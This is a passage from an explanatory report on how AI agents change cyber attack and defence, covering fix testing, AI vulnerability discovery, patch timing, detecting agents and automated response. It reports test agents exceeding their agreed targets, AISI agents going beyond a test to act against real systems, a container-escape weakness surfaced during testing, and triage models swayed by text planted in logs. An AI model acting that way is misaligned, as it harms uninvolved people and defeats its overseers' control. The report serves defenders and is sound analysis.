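The filtering rules mostly failed because the agents put them at the wrong point in the network or in the wrong order, for example blocking traffic after an earlier rule had already allowed it. The agents also couldn't add or move devices, so nobody tested a properly redesigned network. The low figures therefore don't show that segmentation is ineffective, only that a sensible-looking rule can easily have no effect.

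The high figures probably overstate how well the defences on individual machines work. A scripted attacker that loses the program it uses to pack up files fails at that step, whereas an agent would look for another program that does the same job. Frydman and colleagues tested only Linux machines and excluded attackers who adapt. Their definition of success is also generous, since a defence can meet it even if the attacker still gets the data. When they combined the successful defences, the share of attack steps that worked fell by about 52 percentage points, with little further gain after the fourth.

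A defender worried about agents should therefore test a fix twice. The first test is to replay the original attack, which takes little effort and exposes a fix that does nothing. The second is to give a testing agent the same goal as the original attack and let it look for a way around the fix.

### What can go wrong with a testing agent

A testing agent can do much of what an attacking agent can, including access systems it shouldn't, as models from four developers did during last summer's security tests. Telling it to stay within the agreed targets is not enough. The agent's machine should be unable to connect to anything else, the agent's accounts should expire when the test ends, and someone should be able to stop the agent at any moment.

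Isolation can also fail. During a routine COHORT run, the agents' work turned up a known weakness that can let a program escape its container, the sealed-off environment it runs in. Frydman and colleagues say safe use requires both an isolated test network and human review of every accepted change.

Tests can also break the system being tested. Running them on a copy is safest, but few small firms have one. Northgate could test its login server on a quiet Sunday, after checking that it can restore the server from backup. The test report also needs protection because it lists unrepaired flaws.

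### Utilities, hospitals and small organisations

An organisation can follow advice to patch within hours only if it has someone to do it and can switch the system off. A hospital can't interrupt a patient's scan for an update, and a water company has to keep the pumps running. Both may depend on equipment that outlasts its software by many years. Smaller organisations are short of security staff and have too little money for companies to design products for their needs. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find.

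Reducing exposure is especially valuable for organisations that can't patch quickly. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted many English hospitals by exploiting a Windows flaw that already had a patch. The National Audit Office found that hospitals could have kept the worm out by managing their internet-facing firewalls, even if they hadn't patched. An autonomous agent might have tried another way in, but it would have had fewer options.

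There is some evidence that warning organisations about specific vulnerable devices prompts them to act. In 2023 CISA, the American cyber security agency, sent 1,754 such warnings about devices it could see from the internet, and the owners patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of them, or 49%. This approach suits small organisations because they don't have to find the vulnerable devices themselves. However, CISA had no comparison group, and some owners might have acted without a warning.

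According to British government figures, organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Part of that difference must exist because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. The figure is still encouraging because the scheme requires little beyond the basics described above.

General advice has less evidence behind it. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* condenses the national agency's guidance into five urgent steps. These are easier for a busy school or clinic to use than a long manual, but nobody has published figures on how many readers carry them out.

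Both sets of figures also predate the autumn's attacks, and no public study has measured what protects a small organisation against agents. About half of the devices covered by the American warnings remained unfixed, even though the warnings were specific. This suggests that a government that wants to help water companies and clinics should pay for technicians to go in and make the repairs, as well as for more scanning.

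## Finding and patching vulnerabilities first

A technician who visits a clinic can install only the patches that software makers have released. Before that, someone has to find each flaw, preferably before attackers do, and someone has to fix it.

Fixing the flaw in Northgate's login software involved six steps. A researcher found it (discovery), then checked that it was real and worked out how much harm it could do (confirmation). The researcher privately told the software's maker, which wrote a patch (repair). The researcher or the maker described the flaw in public (disclosure) at about the time the maker published the patch (release). The IT manager then had to put the patch on the server (installation), and after three weeks he still hadn't. AI has made the first three steps much faster, at least for companies that control their own code, but it has done far less to speed up installation.

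### Discovery, confirmation and repair

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. Seven teams reached the final. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the contest, calls it the largest such competition so far.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 a task. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Some older articles give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws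 and later corrected the number.

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, so a company running only one of them should expect less. The contest also stopped at the third step, so maintainers didn't have to agree to the patches and users didn't have to install them.

Models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities since then. The best results on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Results on the Firefox browser improved similarly. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high severity. Soon afterwards, Mozilla tested Claude Mythos Preview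 and fixed 271 flaws in a single release.

Models also save preparation time. Security engineers often use fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what makes it crash. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing laboratory for a widely used code library in under a day. The security firm's engineers think one of their own specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

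Confirming vulnerabilities is harder to speed up. Google has had some success with Chrome, where a person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes sorting each bug report. Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, reported that an automated system now removes duplicates, reproduces the bug, rates it and sends it to the right team, and that Google estimates this saves hundreds of working hours a month. To fix a bug, one agent drafts several patches, a second picks the best and a third writes tests for it. A person then reviews the result.

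Anthropic, which mostly scans other people's code, still relies on outside security firms to check what its models find. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so the share that were both new and likely to be fixed is lower.

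The models are worse at judging severity. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). An organisation that patches in order of the model's ratings would therefore spend a good part of its time on flaws that are less serious than rated or not real.

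### How many flaws have a fix

The three companies' results differ mainly in who has to accept the repair.

| Programme | Found | Fixed | Who decides on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, two Chrome releases | At least 1,072 | 1,072 | Google's own engineers |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits, to late October | 2,036 potential bugs | 466 | Maintainers of 70 codebases |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, 6,009 of them confirmed | 629 | Maintainers of 680 projects |

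Google fixed more security bugs in those two releases than in the previous 23 combined. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 30 November 2026). Companies using the Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic says they were fast because they were repairing their own code.

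Open-source repairs go more slowly. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, so the 629 patches cover about 12% of them. In Patch the Planet, a scheme OpenAI supports, 23% of the potential bugs have a merged fix. This rate is probably higher partly because Trail of Bits engineers often write the patches themselves, though their count also includes ordinary bugs, which may be easier to fix.

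In June the security writer Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic's programme over the same gap. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are released, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered them. Until then, they can't tell whether the finding was important.

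VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 entries in that ledger were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's headline total is 629, almost three times as many. On either count, most of the reported flaws are still unfixed.

Two of VulnCheck's other arguments are weaker. It took a jump in the ledger's duplicates from 2 to 1,670 as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump mostly reflects poor bookkeeping. VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous, because it found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But attacks would also be rare if the patches arrived in time, so the low number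 is consistent with either explanation.

### The maintainers' workload

Many maintainers are volunteers, and each report takes up their time even if it turns out to be wrong. By May several had told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner in October in response to its own shortage of reviewers, but the tool may add to maintainers' work. It checks a project's code for free and sends the findings to maintainers who have signed up, without a person reviewing them first. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a program that a vast range of other software uses to transfer data. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on the 94.2% rate, but that rate covers findings the security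 firms had reviewed, and these reports had not been through that review. Three-quarters of the reports that curl's maintainers had decided on gave them work but no vulnerability to fix.

For Patch the Planet, OpenAI says Trail of Bits engineers checked every security issue before passing it on, because the AI models also produce many false alarms. In the first week the engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers had accepted 37 of them when Trail of Bits published its account. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes themselves within hours of hearing about the problems.

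For projects without such help, Trail of Bits suggests starting with duplicate reports, since even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones. False alarms and inflated severity ratings are harder to deal with. The firm got the best results where a project had written down what it considers an attack and how it rates severity, in a file that AI tools read before they report anything. Writing the file takes a maintainer perhaps a day or two and should improve every later report from anyone who uses it.

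Money would also help. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes its funding for work to turn AI findings into finished repairs. But the most useful thing an AI company can give a volunteer maintainer is probably a tested patch attached to the vulnerability report.

### When to tell the public

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. With open-source software they can start earlier, because the repaired code is often public before the update is. Google calls the time between the code becoming public and the update's release the "patch gap". For Chrome it has typically been weeks, and Android Authority (2026) reported in July that Google was trying out two security releases a week to shorten it.

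Keeping quiet about a flaw is risky too, because somebody else may find it. As a compromise, researchers usually give the software's maker 90 days from the private report to release a patch. If the patch comes out sooner, they wait about another 45 days before publishing full details, so that users have time to install it.

Anthropic thinks this timetable is now too slow. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports Anthropic makes on 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish technical details 30 days after a patch. It argues that models can help write fixes and that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. It says it is seeing more of these repeat discoveries but gives no figure, even though its argument depends on how common they are.

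The new 30-day deadline suits a company like Google but looks tight for volunteers. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that had been patched, and most had not. If Anthropic publishes an unpatched flaw at the deadline, users can switch off or shield the software, but attackers learn about the flaw the same day. Anthropic's other commitments will matter more to a small project than the deadline itself. It promises extra time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings.

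### Installation

None of this protects Northgate until the IT manager installs the patch. Martin reported, citing the NCSC's annual review, that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had patches.

Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, while mass exploitation typically appeared within about five days. If the same fraction of the remaining vulnerable systems is fixed each day, and half are fixed after *h* days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 0.5 to the power of *t/h*. With *h* = 55 and *t* = 5, about 94% of the systems would still be vulnerable by the time mass exploitation typically appears.

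To get the share down to 10% by day five, half the systems would need the patch within about a day and a half.

| Time to patch half of all systems | Still vulnerable after 1 day | Still vulnerable after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 94% |
| 14 days | 95% | 78% |
| 7 days | 91% | 61% |
| 1.5 days | 63% | 10% |
| 7 hours | 9% | Almost none |

Both of Verizon's figures predate the current models, and attackers probably now need less than five days. An agent can try a new exploit on thousands of systems as soon as somebody has written it. If attackers need one day, defenders have to patch half their systems in about seven hours to reach the same 10%. The NCSC's advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours is therefore about right, although it may sound unrealistic to a firm with one IT manager.

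The 2026 figure for repair worsens the outlook in one common case. If an attacker finds a flaw on the day the maintainer hears about it, every user is vulnerable for the two weeks it takes on average to write a patch. At the old rate of installation, it would take another 183 days to reduce the share of vulnerable systems to 10%, or about 197 days in all. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems were patched every day and a half, the total would be 19 days, most of it spent waiting for the patch. Writing patches faster therefore makes little difference while installation is slow, but it becomes important once installation is quick.

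The assumption of a constant rate is crude, because automatic updates reach many machines in the first days while a long tail of forgotten ones stays vulnerable for months. An average also hides the risk to a single organisation. If each of a firm's 20 servers has a 10% chance of being unpatched, independently of the others, an agent that checks all 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that is unpatched.

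### The patch wave

AI has also increased the number of patches to install. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, had already warned organisations to prepare for a rush of updates as AI exposed decades of mistakes (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*).

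A steady increase in patches can overwhelm a team that was only just coping. Suppose Northgate needs two critical patches a week and applies them with the 55-day half-life in Verizon's figures. The average wait is then 79 days, so about 23 patches are outstanding at any time. If the number needed each week rises 3.5-fold and the wait stays the same, about 79 are outstanding. The wait would probably grow too, because the IT manager has no more hours than before. With a half-life of a day and a half, only about two would be outstanding even at the higher rate.

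Nobody can work that fast by hand. The NCSC advises automatic updates wherever possible. Software makers can remove some of the remaining delay. For instance, many people put off restarting their browser, so Google is working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

### Outages from hurried patches

Organisations delay patches partly because an update can break working systems. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. The update had reached customers quickly and automatically, which is how defenders now need to deliver patches.

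Jeremie Harris, head of the AI security company Gladstone AI, raised a similar concern in November 2026. He said AI is speeding up patching and that rapid fixes can cause disruption, EconoTimes reported.

Staged installation reduces the danger and adds little delay. An organisation puts the patch on a few machines, watches them for some hours, and then continues with the rest, keeping a way to undo the change. Four hours of watching hardly matters against a wait of 55 days. It matters more if attackers are already using the flaw, and then a firm may do better to take the system offline until the first machines have run the patch without trouble. Northgate has one login server and can't stage anything, so it depends on the maker having staged the patch with other customers.

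### Software with fewer flaws

Software makers can also avoid some of these repairs by not introducing the flaws. This takes years, but it is the only approach that reduces the number of patches everyone else has to install.

The cheapest way to find vulnerabilities first is to check code before release. Google's AI tools scan every change to Chrome once a day, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, Paganini reported. Such checks work on code written by people or by AI, and they matter more as AI writes a larger share of new code, since a model can repeat the same unsafe pattern in thousands of programs. But the reviewing model may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, so it makes sense to use a different one, along with conventional tests.

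In older languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers can often use this to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. About two-thirds of the flaws with public records on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, though the company has scanned a lot of C code, where such errors are more common.

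The best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in these languages. They left most of the old code alone, which worked partly because its flaws had been getting rarer as people found and fixed them. AI may make old code less safe to leave alone, since it is good at finding flaws that people missed, including one in Chrome that was more than 13 years old.

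Rewriting old code is the obvious response, and AI should make it less work. Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender, an agent that repairs individual flaws and also rewrites code to remove whole classes of them. In its first six months, open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes. Google plans to move the riskiest parts of Chrome to Rust and is meanwhile adding protections to the remaining C++. A rewrite can introduce new mistakes, so it is easiest to justify for code that handles files and messages from untrusted sources.

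Formal verification offers the strongest assurance. Engineers specify exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The original proof, finished in 2009, took roughly 20 person-years. Computers can now write and check many such proofs, so verification should take much less labor. Encryption libraries and login systems are good candidates for it.

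A proof covers only what the engineers specified, and they may forget a requirement. It also assumes that the hardware works as described. It doesn't cover how customers use the program, so it would not have removed the database password from Northgate's script.

The main obstacle to all three remedies is commercial. Martin quoted Whitehouse's view that the industry knows how to build secure products but has too little financial reason to do it. The maker of the login software saves money by shipping early, while Northgate pays for the break-in. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause, which would move some of that cost to the maker. Any such law would have to exempt volunteers, who already receive the most bug reports and would otherwise face lawsuits too.

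## Detecting agents inside a network

An intruder who gets into Northgate's login server still has to find the database password, log in to the database and copy the records out. Each step leaves traces in the firm's logs of activity on its systems. The firewall logs connections, the server logs sign-ins, and the database can log every query. Monitoring software on a machine can also log which programs started and what they changed.

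A security team normally can't see the instructions an attacker gave an agent, or the agent's reasoning, so it has to work out from the logs whether there is an intruder. Whether that intruder is a person or an agent matters mainly because an agent leaves the team less time to respond.

### Why known indicators fail

Checking files and connections against known indicators of compromise works only if the attacker reuses something from an earlier attack. Changing one character in a file changes its hash, and a newly rented server has a new address.

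In 2025 Google's threat researchers documented PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour, so a fingerprint would go out of date before most security teams received it. Specialists have long written malware that alters itself, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect self-altering malware to become the default now that a model can do the rewriting.

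Intruders can also use the administrative tools already on a victim's machines instead of malware. Defenders often catch people who do this by their habits, such as running the same few commands in the same order, but an agent may not follow such a pattern. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), an experiment with attack software driven by small language models, the agent's sequence of commands varied from run to run.

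Checking for indicators is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and may well catch people who download a public framework and run it unchanged.

### Signals in an intruder's behaviour

An agent can vary its tools more easily than its goal. Whatever commands it uses at Northgate, it has to look around, get a password and reach the database. On an ordinary day, someone may well read a script, log in to the database or upload a large file, but one server doing all three in ten minutes is much less common. Irregular suggests also watching for the checks an intruder makes to confirm that a stolen login works.

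*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how much connecting events improves attack detection in a simulated company network with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. The network was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Simple rules that judged each event alone found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Canale therefore counted only the attacks that a method could find with at most ten false alarms a day. Adding up weak signals about the same person, device or program found 49% of attacks within that limit. For attacks that crossed several systems, passing some of the suspicion to linked accounts and machines raised the share found from 62% to 81%.

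These are best-case figures, because the simulated company logged everything and could link every device to its owner. On real login records from a single source, the same methods found the attackers within the limit only once. The simulated attacks also didn't come from language models. *ChainWatch* (2026) proposes a detector for AI agent systems. It would label each action with its stage in an attack and raise an alarm at a suspicious progression, but nobody has built it yet.

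Pace is another possible signal, since an agent can issue commands faster than anyone can type. It is weak by itself because ordinary scripts are also fast and an attacker can slow down. *Whetstones* (2026) found that detection recovered when the detector also counted unusual actions over a longer period. On the test machine, the detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless activity.

How widely an account searches the network may be a more useful signal. A driver's account needs one or two services, while an agent looking for a way in tries everything it can reach. The NCSC saw this behaviour in the autumn's incidents, so this signal has the best support from real attacks, though incident reports don't provide a false-alarm rate.

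Defenders can also detect agents by how they react to failure. In *Tiny Enough to Break In*, the agent got stuck in loops, repeated similar commands and kept running into blocks, all clearly visible in the record of its actions. But the agent's own controller detected these patterns, using a fuller record than a victim would have. Larger models probably get stuck less often.

Each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice even a competent agent. If each has a 5% chance of attracting attention, defenders have a 56% chance of noticing at least one of sixteen independent failed attempts. At 10% each, the chance is 81%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling with a similar result, in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

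Conventional network monitoring can also detect some agents. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that on 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's own test agents had gone beyond the test and were acting against real people and systems.

### Noisy for now

The frameworks used in the autumn's attacks are noisy, but the NCSC has warned that later ones may be stealthier. The agency named ARTEX as the main framework in the autumn's attacks and, as Martin reported, listed five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon.

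These agents are noisy largely because they try every password on every service, which produces many failures in a short time. To be quieter, an agent has to slow down, which gives defenders more time. But even at one attempt a minute, it can make 10,000 attempts in a week. An attacker whose software needs no supervision loses little by waiting that long, so defenders shouldn't count on agents staying noisy.

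The agency also learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, which makes the typical agent look easier to detect than it is. A laboratory result suggests this bias could be large. *ZERO-APT* (2026) tested four automated attack systems against a defence that combined detection rules with a language model. Detection rates ranged from about 31% to 72%, and the defence detected the systems that succeeded most often at the lowest rates. The false-alarm rate was 3.8% where detection was lowest.

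A detection rate also leaves out how long detection took. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) sets up a more useful test. An AI defender starts work on a simulated network half an hour before an AI attacker arrives, and the researchers time how long the defender takes to notice the attacker's first visible action. An alarm after ten minutes could save Northgate's customer records, but after ten hours it would probably only help explain how they got out.

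### Telling hostile agents from an organisation's own

An organisation's own agents can also produce many of these signals. Suppose Northgate's accounts department uses an agent to match invoices with deliveries. It works at night, opens hundreds of records in quick succession and tries again when something fails.

Such agents already generate a lot of alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites data from the security company Intezer showing that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. Intezer has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells products for handling alerts, but an increase is unsurprising when so many companies are adopting agents.

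Network traffic can reveal agent activity. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) distinguished several kinds of agent behaviour by the timing and size of messages, without reading them, and scored 88.9% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, these were ordinary agents exchanging messages with their users, and detecting an agent doesn't show whether it is hostile. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) used planted traps to identify which of 15 candidate models was behind an attack, and was right 90% to 92% of the time. But attackers and honest companies often use the same models, so identifying the model doesn't show whether an agent is hostile either.

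A more practical first step is to list the organisation's own agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a free tool that looks for agents employees have installed without permission. It combines several weak clues that Windows already records, such as running programs and recent connections, so it can find a short home-made script as well as a well-known product. Northgate can then give each approved agent its own account and a narrow job. If the invoice agent opens the payroll files, somebody should investigate, whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or it has malfunctioned.

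### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Even an accurate detector can be nearly useless when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems log 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others would produce 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

The detector finds 9 of the 10 hostile events among a million, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. The security team therefore gets about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. At five minutes an alert, reading them all would take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people.

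Catching all ten hostile events would hardly help, because the team would still have about 1,010 alerts to read. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only nine false alarms a day, about one for every 111,000 harmless events. If the 2.7% rate in *Whetstones* applied to every event here, the detector would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day.

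If all the hostile events belong to one intrusion, a team can miss some of them and still discover it. A stricter detector that caught only 30% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, would produce about 13 alerts a day, 3 of them real. If each hostile event had an independent 30% chance of detection, the detector would catch at least one of the ten 97% of the time. Assuming independence is generous, since an agent that avoids detection once may do so repeatedly, but this would still be the better detector for most teams.

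Published tests often hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. In test sets that included both hostile or abnormal examples and normal ones, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the total. If 16.5% of events were hostile, more than 99% of the first detector's alerts would be correct. Buyers need to know how many false alarms a detector raises in an ordinary week on a network like theirs.

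### Letting AI sort the alerts

In a study cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unread. A language model can triage every alert by reading it, looking up related events and closing the alert if it seems harmless. In a controlled test cited in the same source, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster than those working manually, and were more accurate. Hugging Face's monitoring, which detected last summer's break-in, used a language model for triage.

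The model can close a real alert. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, about 105 of the 1,009 alerts would remain, including five or six of the nine real ones. A team that could read only a third of the original alerts, chosen at random, would see about three real ones. The model would therefore help that team, but a team that could read every alert would see all nine without it.

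This comparison assumes that the attacker does nothing to influence the model. Logs contain text that attackers can write, such as file names, and Canale found that innocent explanations planted there made the model dismiss more attacks. Further training can also make a model dismiss more attacks. A small model that originally closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types closed between 43% and 86% after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues had warned that a triage system might prioritize reducing the number of alerts over finding attacks.

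Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was very confident. With Gemini 4 in this role, the whole system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. On three new simulated networks, the system kept 57% and the model dismissed four attacks. But the system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it, which is a serious weakness against agents that keep changing their methods.

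The model should also run only after cheaper detectors have picked out the suspicious events. In *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026), the strongest general models raised false alarms on more than 12% of harmless network recordings, while a specialised detector did so on 0.8%. A small model can still be useful on a narrow task. In a small experiment covering only logins, reported in *From Noise to Signal* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B missed fewer attacks than two standard monitoring tools and raised few false alarms.

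AI triage is therefore worth using where people can't read all the alerts, as long as it can't close the most serious ones. Someone should also reopen a random sample of closed alerts every week, since otherwise nobody will know how many attacks the model is dismissing.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents would be easier to tell apart if they identified themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals, require an identifier from any outside agent that uses their systems.

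In one scheme, OpenID Connect for Agents, a trusted identity service issues the agent a digitally signed token. The token records the agent's permanent identifier, the organisation responsible for it, its underlying model, the actions it may take and the person who authorised it. The signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered this information, and a registry shows whether the identifier is still valid. Another scheme, Web Bot Auth, signs each web request to prove which organisation operates the agent, but does not necessarily distinguish one agent from another.

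The recipient logs the identifier, what the agent asked for and when, for every request. In Mittelsteadt and colleagues' fictional example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts asking for the patient's past records. The token covers only claims, so the insurer blocks the agent, warns other healthcare organisations and calls the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

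An attacker running an open-weight model won't volunteer an identifier, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most agents on attackers' own computers to lack one. Identifiers can still reduce unexplained activity. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example came from identified agents doing permitted work. If the team left those until last, it would start with 409 alerts. These would include all nine real ones unless an attacker had hijacked or impersonated an approved agent.

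A missing or invalid identifier justifies closer checks and tighter limits but does not prove an attack, particularly while few legitimate agents have valid identifiers. Agents that work through an ordinary web browser may look just like human users, and attackers can steal tokens or keep changing identities. A valid signature proves who issued the token, but not that the agent will behave as described.

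Several incompatible schemes are competing, and a bank won't want to support them all. Detailed logs may also conflict with privacy laws that limit how much personal data a company keeps. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with finance and healthcare, where regulators already impose security rules, and give money to operators who can't afford the change. That seems sensible, but the main benefit will probably be catching hijacked or misused business agents rather than finding criminals who run their own.

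### Automatic or human-approved response

Once an alert looks real, a person or an automated system has to act on it quickly. Some ARTEX attackers had administrator access in under three hours, so a response that waits until the next working day may come too late. In a simulated exercise that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, an AI assistant working with human analysts cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes, which would have given the team a chance to stop those attackers.

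In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why defenders can't automate everything. As Martin summarises it, an attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defending agent often has no clear sign of success, and its mistakes can disrupt live systems. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

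False alarms strengthen this argument. If software disconnected a machine for each of the 1,009 alerts in the earlier example, about 1,000 disconnections a day would be mistakes. An automatic response therefore needs much better evidence than an alert that a person reviews before acting.

The agency suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Applied to Northgate, those five factors might lead to something like this:

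| Response | If the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the alert and collect related logs | Nobody outside the team notices | Software |
| End one login session | One person has to log in again | Software |
| Disconnect one office laptop | One person can't work until someone reconnects it | Software, which then calls the IT manager |
| Disconnect the drivers' login server | Drivers lose access to their routes | The IT manager |
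| Disable every administrator account | Nobody can carry out repairs | The IT manager, with a colleague |

Chismon would have a person weigh each action, but for the first three rows it should be enough for the IT manager to approve the rule in advance and answer for the results. The login server is harder. If the IT manager is asleep and nobody covers for him, requiring his approval lets an intruder carry on until morning. Northgate could let software disconnect the server at night, when few drivers need it, if two independent signals agree. A water company can use fewer such rules, because blocking traffic can interfere with pumps and its alarms may not distinguish an attack from an equipment fault.

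Tests of automated defence need to count the damage the defender does. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does this on a simulated network of 37 machines, where the defending agent has two hours to limit the combined damage from the attack and its own actions. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reported in May that an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents, working with little human help, finished seventh out of 11 in a live contest against ten teams of eight college students. Newer models would probably do better, but beating some student teams is far from showing that an agent can safely be left in charge of a hospital's network.

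Britain nevertheless plans to use defensive agents on a national scale. CPO Magazine reports that GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, is developing a system called Cyber Shield with the government's science and technology department. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and "blue" agents would defend them. Computer Weekly describes the aim as defence "without necessarily needing human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with Chismon's insistence that a person weigh each action.

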